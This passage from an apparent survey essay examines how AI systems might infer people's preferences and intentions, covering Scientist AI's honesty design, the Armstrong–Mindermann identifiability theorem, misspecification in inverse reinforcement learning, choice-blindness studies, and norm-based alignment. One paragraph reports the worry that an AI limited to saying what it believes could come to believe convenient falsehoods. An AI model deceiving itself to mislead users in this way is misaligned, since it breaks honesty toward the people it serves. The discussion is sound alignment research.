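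This is a weak criticism of the mathematics, because Bengio and colleagues define honesty in their own technical sense, and every theorem would still hold if they replaced the word with "reliability". The choice of word matters more for users, who may expect an honest adviser to mention things they didn't ask about. In one of Nejati-Mehr and colleagues' examples, John asks his new girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. A Predictor could likewise give users accurate probabilities but leave them with a false impression because they asked the wrong question.

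They also argue that honesty doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since telling the truth is sometimes wrong, for example to a murderer looking for his victim. Scientist AI's designers accept this, so they add a guardrail. But the guardrail has to estimate what the person asking will do with the answer, because the same true statement about a poison might help a toxicologist or help someone poison another person. To judge which answers to withhold, the system would need good models of its users' intentions, and verified facts about intentions are especially scarce.

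Scientist AI does avoid one known problem with honesty as a goal for AI. Owain Evans and colleagues warned in 2021 that a system allowed to say only what it believes has an incentive to believe falsehoods it would benefit from saying. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues reply that an agent who deceives itself to mislead others is acting dishonestly overall. Bengio and colleagues try to remove the incentive by never letting the system benefit from what it says.

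### What LawZero has built so far

No prototype or experimental test of Scientist AI was publicly known by early December 2026. Bengio and colleagues' safety paper proposes experiments but doesn't report any. LawZero's research page lists one experimental paper, which shows that existing language models can detect when researchers have disturbed their internal activity. The finding is relevant to AI safety, but the paper doesn't test the Scientist AI design.

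LawZero has the means to try this. Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. In July 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) intends to use to train and evaluate core components at scale.

The real Predictor would be trained from scratch, but Bengio and colleagues suggest that researchers could run a first test by further training an existing language model on rewritten data. Researchers could then compare its answers to pairs of questions that differ only in format, such as whether guidebooks say that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and whether it is. Popular errors with well-known corrections would be too easy, because the model could repeat the correction. A harder test would use claims that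 nearly everyone accepted until recently. The training data would leave out the corrections but include enough measurements to show that the claims are false.

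## Can preferences be recovered from words and actions?

Researchers can check a system's answer about the Great Wall against measurements, but they have to infer what a person wants from what she says and does. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that no record of her words and actions, however long, is enough by itself to determine what she wants.

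### One order, four explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person in two parts. Her reward function R scores each possible action in each situation by how much she wants it. Her planner p, which contains all her good sense, bad habits and blind spots, turns those scores into behaviour. Her policy π is the complete list of what she would do in every situation:

π = p(R).

An observer sees only π and must infer p and R from it. Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the observer already knows all of π, so further observation would add nothing.

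Suppose a woman tells her friends that she wants salad, then orders cake. Most people would guess that she wants to eat healthily but gives in to temptation. The table uses invented scores to compare that guess with three readings that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate.

| Reading | Say "salad" | Say "cake" | Order salad | Order cake | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is weak-willed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Takes the best option when talking, and the sweetest when ordering |
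| She wants exactly what she does | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the highest score |
| She wants the opposite and always fails | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the lowest score |
| She wants nothing and acts by rote | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Says "salad" and orders cake, whatever the scores |

All four rows produce the same behaviour, but what an assistant should order for her depends on which one is true. It should order salad if she is weak-willed or always fails, and cake if she does exactly what she wants. If she acts by rote, it makes no difference which it orders.

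In this case, she may want exactly what she does, since she could love cake and want her friends to think she eats salad. But it would be absurd to assume this about her whole life, because she would then have to want to forget her password every time she forgets it.

Any reward function, even one that favours being rained on, can be paired with a planner that outputs a person's actual behaviour whatever the rewards are. The pair fits everything the person does. Without some restriction on planners, a person's behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function.

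This ignorance can lead to bad choices. If someone scores salad at −1 and cake at 1, on a scale from −1 to 1, an assistant that orders them salad loses 2 points compared with ordering cake. Choosing by coin toss loses 1 point on average. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that no strategy can guarantee a loss below half of the worst possible one.

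Inverse reinforcement learning has other ambiguities, but they are easier to deal with. Multiplying every score by ten changes none of her choices, so the scale of the scores doesn't matter. Two reward functions that lead to the same choices in one environment may lead to different choices in another, so an observer who knows that she always chooses optimally can tell them apart by watching her in more environments. This doesn't work if the observer doesn't know her planner, because the degenerate readings fit her behaviour in every environment.

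### Why simplicity does not settle it

The natural reply is that the degenerate readings are contrived, and scientists routinely prefer simple explanations to contrived ones. A standard formal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something.

The degenerate readings do very well by this measure. Any planner and reward function that explain her behaviour contain enough information to compute it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each degenerate reading adds only a little code to a program for her behaviour. The rote reading adds an instruction to ignore the scores. The reading that she wants exactly what she does adds code that gives a score of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, then picks the highest score.

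Even the correct account of her has a twin that is about equally simple. Reverse every score, then use a planner −p that reverses the scores back before it acts on them. By definition (−p)(R) = p(−R), so

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

The twin wants the reverse of everything she really wants, and behaves exactly as she does.

Parts of this argument are only semi-formal. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account of her takes a single symbol. The results hold for "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as reversing the scores take little code, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the problem remains if one also counts running time, or limits the complexity of the planner or the reward function separately.

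They also conjecture that the sensible account is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how far each choice falls short of what she wants, and her behaviour doesn't contain that information. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to quantify every such effect exactly.

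This conjecture may be wrong. If her behaviour comes from desires and faulty planning, the shortest program for it may consist of those two parts, and the sensible account would then be about as short as the degenerate ones. But its reversed twin would be about as short too, so length still wouldn't single out the sensible account.

One might also object that the argument proves too much, because it also applies to physics. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions, and someone could make a degenerate version of this division by putting the whole history into the laws. Physicists can partly avoid this problem by repeating an experiment from different starting conditions, but nobody can rerun the same person with different desires.

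Any method that treats the shortest explanation of a person's behaviour as the true one can favour a degenerate explanation over the sensible one. Suppose each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's prior probability. A degenerate explanation that is 10 bits shorter than the sensible one then starts out 1,024 times as probable. Since both predict everything the person does, no observation of their behaviour will ever change those odds.

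Scientist AI and the training method from Ruan and colleagues both favour simple explanations. That is reasonable for facts about the Great Wall, because a false account of the wall should eventually conflict with some measurement. But the reversed account of a person fits all of her behaviour, so observing her can't rule it out.

Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer. Their system would assess statements such as "she wants the salad", which get their meaning from the way people use the word "wants". People don't say that someone wants the opposite of everything she pursues. Human text therefore contains many of the assumptions needed to exclude the degenerate readings. But a system that relies on them is excluding those readings with assumptions taken from people, not through simplicity.

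### Knowing what counts as a mistake

Christiano, who helped pose the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, raises the same difficulty without a theorem. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The "easy goal inference problem" is to use these to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants, and he considers it wide open.

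More accurate prediction can't solve this problem, because the table already predicts perfectly. To do better than the person, a machine needs to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, as the machine in the chess example did. Christiano doubts that describing all human error is any easier than describing all human behaviour. He thinks simple models of error are good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

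Steinhardt and Evans show how a wrong model of error can mislead. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. One model assumes she is rational except for random slips. After six days, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally does it, the model's explanation for the whole sequence is randomness, and its estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it started. Another model allows that she may give too much weight to immediate unpleasantness, as procrastinators do. It never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

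An observer can also be wrong about what a person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes she knew it was closed may conclude that she wanted a walk.

Prediction scores may not reveal that a model is wrong about someone's preferences. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model that represents her as enjoying the work predicts her correctly 99% of the time. A model with the right goal but a few wrong details could score lower. They acknowledge that the way she works might reveal her goal, which would give the better model an advantage.

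### How much do small errors matter?

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that nobody will ever have a perfect model of how people behave. It therefore matters whether small errors in the model cause small or large errors in the preferences inferred with it.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that both can happen. In the worst case, a tiny error in the model produces a very large error in the inferred preferences. But this case requires someone whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions that the observer happens to see. Under a further condition, the expected error is limited:

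expected squared error in the preferences ≤ (2 / c) × error in the model.

Here c measures how sharply the behaviour distinguishes one set of preferences from another, and the error in the model is the average mismatch between predicted and actual choices. The condition is roughly that as someone's reward for something rises, an action that has become less attractive to her doesn't become attractive again. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation problem can violate this condition.

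They also tested the idea with 10 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer had to infer the pad's position from their behaviour. The inferred position became more accurate when the researchers brought the assumed model closer to how these people played. This is encouraging, but the unknown preference was a single number. The researchers also knew where the pad was, so they could tell how people fell short of the goal, whereas an observer of ordinary life often doesn't know what the goal is.

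Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, and compare reward functions by their numerical distance. Scores of 0.001 and −0.001 are numerically close but express opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

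A person's discount factor is the present value of one unit of reward received a period later. If the observer is even slightly wrong about it, the standard models provably can't guarantee an error below 0.5, a level at which two reward functions are almost unrelated. The same is true if the observer is wrong about what each action leads to.

For example, suppose a woman has a discount factor of 0.90 per year. A banker offers her a deal that costs 90,000 units of reward now and returns 100,000 in a year, so the deal alone is worth 0 to her. She also enjoys dealing with the banker, which is worth 500 to her, so she favours the deal by 500 overall. An observer measures that figure correctly but assumes a discount factor of 0.91, which would make the deal alone worth 1,000. To explain why she favours it by only 500, he concludes that she dislikes the banker by 500. If he had assumed 0.901, a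 deal ten times as large would have led him to the same wrong conclusion.

Not every error is dangerous. In the standard models, misjudging how random someone's choices are only multiplies all her scores by the same number. The dangerous examples are also worst cases. The banker example needs large costs and benefits that almost cancel, and an observer could exclude such reward functions from the start. Skalse and Abate suggest restrictions of this kind, but warn that they must not exclude the true reward function. Hong and colleagues' experiments suggest that natural errors are often milder than the worst case, though they tested only simple games.

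### What assumptions can buy

Economists have long known that they need assumptions to infer preferences. Rawat and Rust explain why by counting unknowns. Suppose a person chooses between two options in each of ten situations. Her behaviour gives ten independent probabilities, one for each situation, but her reward function has 20 scores, one for each option in each situation. Many reward functions will therefore fit her behaviour, even if the economist knows exactly how she plans.

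One set of preferences that always fits a person's choices scores each action by the natural logarithm of the probability that she chooses it. If she orders cake 80% of the time and salad 20%, cake scores −0.22 and salad −1.61. These scores restate her behavior as preferences, so they reproduce her choices perfectly. But they mix what she enjoys now with what she expects to follow, and can therefore give wrong forecasts when the consequences of her choices change.

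To narrow down the possible rewards, economists may assume that rewards follow a formula with only a few unknown numbers, or that they already know the reward for one option in every situation. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of fiction published in instalments, in which researchers assumed that readers who stop reading a story get a reward of 0 from it from then on. The researchers then measured the value of reading on relative to that 0. If such an assumption is wrong, the model can fit the data perfectly and still make bad forecasts.

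More evidence helps if we assume we know how people plan. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that observing a person in two environments can identify her rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. Economists can sometimes infer beliefs as well. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game, and used their choices to infer how they thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. Some forecasts are also the same under every reward function that fits the observed behavior, so economists can make them without choosing one function.

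Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show what an observer can learn from weaker assumptions. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. The observer knows what the system is trying to achieve, and assumes that it understands the effects of both treatments on its usual patients and picks whichever it thinks is better. Some new patients take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models could match on all the usual patients but lead to opposite choices for the new ones. Outcomes are scored from 0 to 1, so the advantage the system sees in one treatment over the other could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The existing data narrow this range to between −0.4 and 0.8, but the observer still can't tell which treatment the system would choose.

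None of this refutes Armstrong and Mindermann, who argue only that such assumptions are necessary and can't come from observation alone. But some are very safe, such as the assumption that Danish car buyers aren't systematically trying to own the cars they like least.

### Watching someone learn

Once a person has settled on a favourite option, her choices reveal little about how much she likes the others. Someone who orders cake every day may like salad almost as much or find it disgusting. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked whether an observer can learn more from someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film.

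The answer depends on how she learns. Suppose the observer assumes only that her average loss from poor choices eventually shrinks towards zero. He can then work out which option is best, but no method is guaranteed to reveal how she values the others, since she might hardly ever try them. Alternatively, he can assume that she chooses each option with probability

P(option) ∝ exp(β × her current estimate of its reward),

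where a larger β means less random choices, and that her estimates approach the truth. Her less favoured choices then become informative. If β is 1 and she settles into watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, she values thrillers 0.69 more than comedies and comedies 1.10 more than documentaries. These are the logarithms of 60/30 and 30/10. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, given enough choices of every option, the observer's average error shrinks over time.

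The extra information comes from how often she picks inferior options, combined with an assumption about why she does so. Watching her learn therefore helps, but an observer still needs a model of how she plans.

### The assumptions people share

People judge one another in this way every day, and often agree about who is being foolish. The theorem applies to them as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these assumptions normative, and compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

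A machine could adopt the same assumptions, perhaps by learning them from the way people discuss each other. But people only partly agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The machine's builders would have to decide whose explanations it should follow.

Evolutionary theory could give an observer independent reasons to expect certain mistakes, because some apparent biases may be sensible shortcuts for a creature with limited time and brainpower. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this is extremely hard to apply in practice, and that it wrongly assumes people's goals roughly match what evolution selects for, when many people use contraception to avoid pregnancy.

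### Can she simply tell us?

Formally, asking the woman what she wants is no different from inferring it from her lunch, though it seems much easier. Saying "salad" was behaviour, just as ordering cake was. Her policy already includes what she would say in reply to every possible question, and her planner includes how she decides what to say.

In practice, asking can help a great deal. Suppose an observer gives a 49% probability to weak will, 49% to a love of cake that she hides from her friends, and 1% to the reversed twin of each explanation. He asks her privately whether she regrets eating the cake. The probability that she says yes is 80% if she is weak-willed and 20% if she secretly loves cake. Under each reversed twin, the probability is the same as under the original explanation.

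| Explanation | Before she answers | After she says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Weak will | 49% | 78.4% |
| Hidden love of cake | 49% | 19.6% |
| Reversed twin of weak will | 1% | 1.6% |
| Reversed twin of hidden love of cake | 1% | 0.4% |

One answer makes weak will four times as probable as a hidden love of cake. But the twins' combined probability was 2% before she spoke, and no answer she could give would change it. Her words help the observer choose among ordinary explanations because he assumed from the start that people are rarely the reverse of what they seem.

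He also has to assume something about her honesty. If she says it is raining when it is, that is some evidence that she generally tells the truth. But he can't check what she says about her desires in the same way, and she may be wrong about them without lying.

People's statements also conflict with one another. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which question order affected how people described their values. In a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. An observer who relies on what people say still has to choose which statements to accept. These conflicts also raise the question of whether people always have stable preferences.

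### Looking inside the brain

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns behaviour, so evidence about how a person reaches her decisions could reveal preferences that her behaviour alone does not. In their poker example, Alice has a hand that only one unlikely hand can beat, but Bob is playing as confidently as if he holds it. Alice stays in. She may want Bob's money and trust the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite desires, to win and to lose, lead to the same action.

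If Alice were a computer program, a programmer might be able to tell the two versions of her apart. One would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and stay in if it was above one half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's manner and stay in if it was below one half. But this works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance.

A brain has no such labels. In a comment to Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that even a perfect model of the brain wouldn't help without a rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases off it. Researchers could look for such a rule by changing a pattern of activity and seeing what else changes, as they do with language models. That might show which pattern tracks the chance of winning, but they would still need a standard for calling one pattern a desire and another a bad habit.

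### What is impossible and what is hard

Data from many people can remove some of the ambiguity if they all plan in the same way. If they also all wanted nothing, as the rote reading assumes, they would behave identically, so differences between them rule that reading out. The differences don't rule out the possibility that everyone wants to do exactly what they do, or that everyone wants the opposite and always fails. Hong and colleagues report that Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from their behaviour on similar tasks, and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge.

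An observer cannot exclude those two readings from behaviour alone, even with unlimited data and computing power. To exclude the reversed reading, the observer only has to assume that people get what they want more often than they would by always choosing the worst option, which almost anyone would accept. To exclude the other, the observer must accept that people make mistakes and say something about which actions are mistakes. Much of the practical difficulty is in identifying the mistakes, because reasonable people disagree about whether a given choice is a mistake or a matter of taste.

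Choosing between ordinary explanations is hard but often possible. Weak will and a hidden love of cake predict different orders when the woman eats alone, or when she has to choose her lunch a day ahead. An observer can see what she orders in these cases, but what he infers will depend on his model of temptation.

The theorem also matters more for some causes of text than for others. A bank statement could show whether a restaurant's owner paid a reviewer, but not whether the reviewer would rather have told the truth and took the money out of weakness, because that depends on her preferences.

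## Are preferences and intentions the right things to model?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes that the woman who orders cake has definite preferences, and shows that her behaviour can't reveal them. But she may not have definite preferences. Psychologists have found that people often form a preference only when asked for one, and that the reasons they give for their choices can be wrong. When a model tries to infer the settled preference behind a remark, there will sometimes be none to infer.

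### Preferences that depend on the question

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked students to choose between pairs of bets with similar average payoffs. In one pair, the first bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average of $3.95. The second gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94. Later, the students considered each bet on its own and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

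Someone who prefers the safe bet to the long shot should want at least as high a price to sell it. But 127 of the 173 students set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the experiments were flawed, but they got the same result in 1979 with real money at stake.

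An observer would infer from the choices alone that these students preferred the safe bet, and from the prices alone that they preferred the other one. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman concluded in 1990 that the main cause of the mismatch was overpricing, because people give too much weight to the size of the prize when they have to name a sum of money. A student could therefore steadily prefer the safe bet and still make predictable errors when she sets prices. A model could represent both the preference and the errors if it treated the form of the question as one of the causes of the answer.

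*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which are more basic. On this view, a model should represent why a student might want the safe bet, perhaps because she hates losing or has rent to pay, and which of these reasons a question brings to mind. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that preferences have layers, from immediate wishes to long-term commitments, and that it is unclear which layer should have authority. For example, the woman at lunch may want the cake now and also want to be someone who eats salad.

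### Reasons that people get wrong

People's explanations of their choices are also less reliable than they seem. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which 52 people judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 12% chose the pair on the far left and 40% chose the pair on the far right. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it.

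Nisbett and Wilson thought that people usually explain their choices by applying a common theory about what leads to such choices, instead of observing the actual cause. Outsiders guessing why somebody did something often give the same explanations as the person who did it. But a shopper who compared stockings from left to right might honestly have found that the last pair felt best. Position would then have affected her judgment, and her explanation would be incomplete rather than false.

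In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed 13% of the swaps immediately. Counting everyone who later claimed to have suspected something, the researchers put detection at no more than 26%. Some people explained their choice with details found only in the photograph they had rejected. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had originally chosen wore none.

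The researchers called this choice blindness. They repeated the trick in a supermarket with 180 shoppers who tasted jam and smelled tea, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Catherine Steenfeldt-Kristensen and Ian Thornton independently found the same effect with objects that people chose by touch. In a later experiment by Johansson's group, people who saw the same pairs of faces again tended to choose the face that the trick had assigned to them. Their mistaken explanation, or the mistaken belief behind it, had apparently become a preference.

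These experiments mostly involve slight preferences between similar things, and nobody would expect the trick to work when someone has a strong preference. Something also made each person choose one face in the first place, even if their later explanation had nothing to do with that cause. The findings therefore show that a choice and its explanation can have different causes, not that choices have no mental causes. A model of text has to account for both the choice and the explanation.

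Suppose a shopper's choice is equally likely to have come from the feel of the stockings or from their position. Suppose also that she would say "they feel better" 80% of the time if the feel was the cause and 60% if position was. Hearing her say it raises the probability that the feel was the cause from 50% to only 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. A system that simply accepted her explanation would be far too confident in it.

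Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people's self-reports are more reliable when they say what they are thinking during a task than when they explain themselves afterwards.

### Three views of belief and desire

Philosophers disagree about what beliefs and desires are, and their answers lead to different designs for an ideal model.

Realists such as Jerry Fodor hold that beliefs and desires are inner states that cause behaviour. Fodor thought of a belief as something like a sentence stored in the brain. In the kind of example he favoured, a stranger phones from another state to invite a professor to lecture, and the professor agrees to arrive on a particular flight. The stranger can then predict where the professor will be next Tuesday afternoon. It is hard to see how he could predict this so well if people didn't have intentions. There is also evidence that thinking doesn't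 depend entirely on words. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) mention in *Large Language Models* that some people with aphasia have limited grammar but can still solve logic puzzles and reason about what others think.

If realism is right, the question "did this reviewer believe the food was good?" has a correct answer even if nobody could ever discover it. An ideal model should then assign that answer a probability, and an explicit model with a separate variable for each belief would resemble what happens in the reviewer's head.

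Daniel Dennett held that beliefs and desires are real patterns in behaviour. He imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. They would miss that she could have placed the same order with countless different movements, by phone or in writing. To see what those movements have in common, they would have to describe her as wanting the shares. For Dennett, a pattern is real if using it gives a shorter description than listing every detail, even if the description makes some mistakes. On his view, a belief needn't correspond to any single thing in the brain.

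On this view, an ideal model should use beliefs and desires wherever they make behaviour easier to predict, but shouldn't expect them to be precise. Dennett accepted that two descriptions of a person might predict her behaviour equally well, with no further fact to make one of them correct. "She prefers the safe bet" might then be true of one student and neither true nor false of another. Scientist AI's designers promise accuracy only for statements that are definitely true or false, so they would need to treat some statements about preferences as cautiously as they treat moral ones.

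On Dennett's account, an observer who attributes beliefs and desires to a person must also start by assuming that the person is mostly rational. That assumption rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed reading.

Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that beliefs and desires might not exist. He considered everyday talk about them to be a theory, and possibly a false one, like the old theory that heat is a fluid. He said the everyday theory had hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, explained almost nothing about sleep, memory, learning or mental illness, and fit poorly with brain science. The usual reply is that no other theory can predict which flight a professor will take. Research on planning and error, such as Alanqary and colleagues' model of people who get stuck in mazes, also suggests that the theory can still improve.

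If Churchland is right, developers should let a network find its own latent variables rather than force them into categories such as "belief". The network would still need to represent what people think about beliefs, because people write contracts, apologies and love letters on the assumption that beliefs and intentions exist. Similarly, a historian can't explain witch trials without knowing what the accusers believed a witch was, even if she doesn't believe in witches herself.

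Dennett's view fits the experiments best. Beliefs and desires predict a great deal about what people do over days and years, but they become vague when someone asks exactly how much a student prefers one bet to another. The choice-blindness experiments don't support Churchland's conclusion, because we explain the results by saying that people had a false belief about their own choice.

Van Dijk and colleagues draw on Dennett to ask when it is reasonable to attribute mental states to a language model itself. Lederman and Mahowald use interpretationism to ask a similar question.

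### Text without one author's intention

The belief-desire-intention model has one writer whose beliefs and desires lead to one intention. Much text doesn't come about this way.

Suppose three inspectors write a restaurant guide. They give a star to any restaurant with good food and good service, and they decide every question by majority vote.

| Inspector | Is the food good? | Is the service good? | Does it deserve a star? |
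|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The guide will state that the food and service are good but that the restaurant doesn't deserve a star. None of the inspectors believes this combination, and it contradicts their own rule. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure meeting a few modest conditions can always avoid this kind of inconsistency. A model that attributed the text to a single author's beliefs would represent that author as incoherent. But a model that represented three people and a vote would predict the text exactly, so the example supports modelling causes in more detail rather than giving up on them. The same applies to laws and diplomatic statements, where people may agree on a wording because each expects to interpret it differently.

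The wording of ritual phrases comes mostly from convention, though the writer usually has some intention, such as being polite. Someone who ends a letter "Yours faithfully" isn't reporting that she is faithful, and "How are you?" is often not a request for information. A table of word frequencies may predict such phrases as well as any model of minds could. Leaving the phrase out can reveal more, for example when a letter between old friends ends without a sign-off.

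In fiction, a model has to separate the author's beliefs from the narrator's. A novelist who writes "I buried him in the garden" wants readers to believe this about her narrator, not about herself. A model can do this by representing an author who represents a character, although an unlabelled story on a web page may look just like a confession.

A growing share of text has no human writer. Graphite, a search-marketing company, ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language articles from a public archive of the web. It reported in October 2025 that machine-written articles had passed half of all new articles in November 2024 and had then roughly levelled off. Ahrefs, which makes search software, examined 900,000 new web pages from April 2025. It classed 2.5% as purely machine-written, 25.8% as purely human and the rest as a mixture. The figures differ partly because Graphite had no category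 for mixed articles. Detectors also make mistakes, and neither estimate covers 2026.

Machine-written text still has causes. If a restaurant owner asks a language model for 50 glowing reviews from 50 imaginary diners, the owner's desire for customers explains all of them. A reader who infers 50 satisfied diners makes the same mistake as one who treats copied claims about the Great Wall of China as independent evidence. But many details, such as the praise for a particular dessert, may reflect nothing that anybody believed or wanted, and be explained only by the model that wrote them and the text it was trained on. An ideal model of the web therefore needs to represent other language models as well as people.

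### Norms in place of preferences

Even if a system could recover someone's preferences perfectly, it might be wrong to make satisfying them its goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise four assumptions that they find, in various combinations, in most work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values):

- People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
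- Rational agents maximise expected utility, meaning the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

One objection from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is that a single number can't represent values that people don't know how to trade off. Suppose a woman can't decide between a job near her ill father and a better-paid job abroad. If the two jobs had exactly equal utility, an extra $100 in salary would make the job abroad better. But she would probably be just as torn as before. They mention intervals as one alternative. The job near her father might be worth between 4 and 9, and the job abroad between 5 and 8. If a small raise shifted the second interval to between 5.1 and 8.1, the two would still overlap,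 so neither job would rank higher.

A defender of ordinary utility could reply that the woman has a definite preference but doesn't yet know what it is. Her indecision looks the same either way, but the difference matters to an assistant. It could try to discover a hidden preference and advise her to take the job she prefers, but if she has no preference, it can only help her decide.

Another objection is that a preference isn't justified just because someone holds it. Expected utility theory requires a person's preferences to be consistent with one another, but someone who consistently wants to hurt people can meet that requirement. Combining preferences across a population doesn't solve this, and it can also hide what people meant. When someone rates one chatbot reply above another, they may be judging which is more accurate, which is more polite, or which they would rather receive. Developers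 lose this distinction when they turn all the ratings into one score.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have AI systems follow normative standards suited to their social roles. A pharmacist has to dispense the right medicine, warn about side effects and refuse a forged prescription, but she doesn't have to satisfy all of a customer's preferences or maximise the happiness of the town. A general-purpose AI assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate these standards, which could differ between systems. The researchers would keep reward functions for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values. They describe their arguments as a research agenda rather than a decisive case.

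This proposal suits people whose preferences aren't fixed. A financial adviser can follow the rule "tell clients about the fees before they sign" without knowing whether a client would accept the fees. Outsiders can also check whether she followed it, which is much easier than checking whether she maximised somebody's utility.

The best defence of preferences is that they protect people from bad norms. In a 1961 survey by the physician Donald Oken, about nine in ten American doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. This was a professional standard, and doctors thought it kind. Most patients wanted to know, and by the end of the 1970s nearly all American doctors preferred to tell them. Negotiation can produce better standards, but it still depends on preferences, because people negotiate for what they want. If only companies and officials take part, the standards will mostly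 suit them.

Defenders can also use the word "preference" broadly enough to include most of what the critics care about. A person may prefer that others keep their promises, that her neighbours do well, or that nobody satisfies her cruel wishes. Economists have used preferences very successfully in practice, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the assumption that people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences "wildly successful" as a theoretical starting point. But the broad definition leaves out people's reasons. Two people may prefer that a friend hear the truth, one because she values honesty and the other because she thinks the truth will help. If they learn that the truth would only hurt, the second person's preference will change, but the first person's may not.

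I think these positions are partly compatible. Norms are a better guide than preferences to what an assistant may do for someone, but to help well, the assistant also has to find out what that person wants. Adopting Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal would therefore change how a system uses inferred preferences, but the system would still need to infer them.

### When the words and the wish differ

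AI companies already have to decide how their assistants should treat a difference between what a user asks for and what she seems to want. OpenAI sets out its rules in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation of the new version, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value.

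According to OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases the user didn't anticipate. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own. The Spec gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can mention this and help her think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

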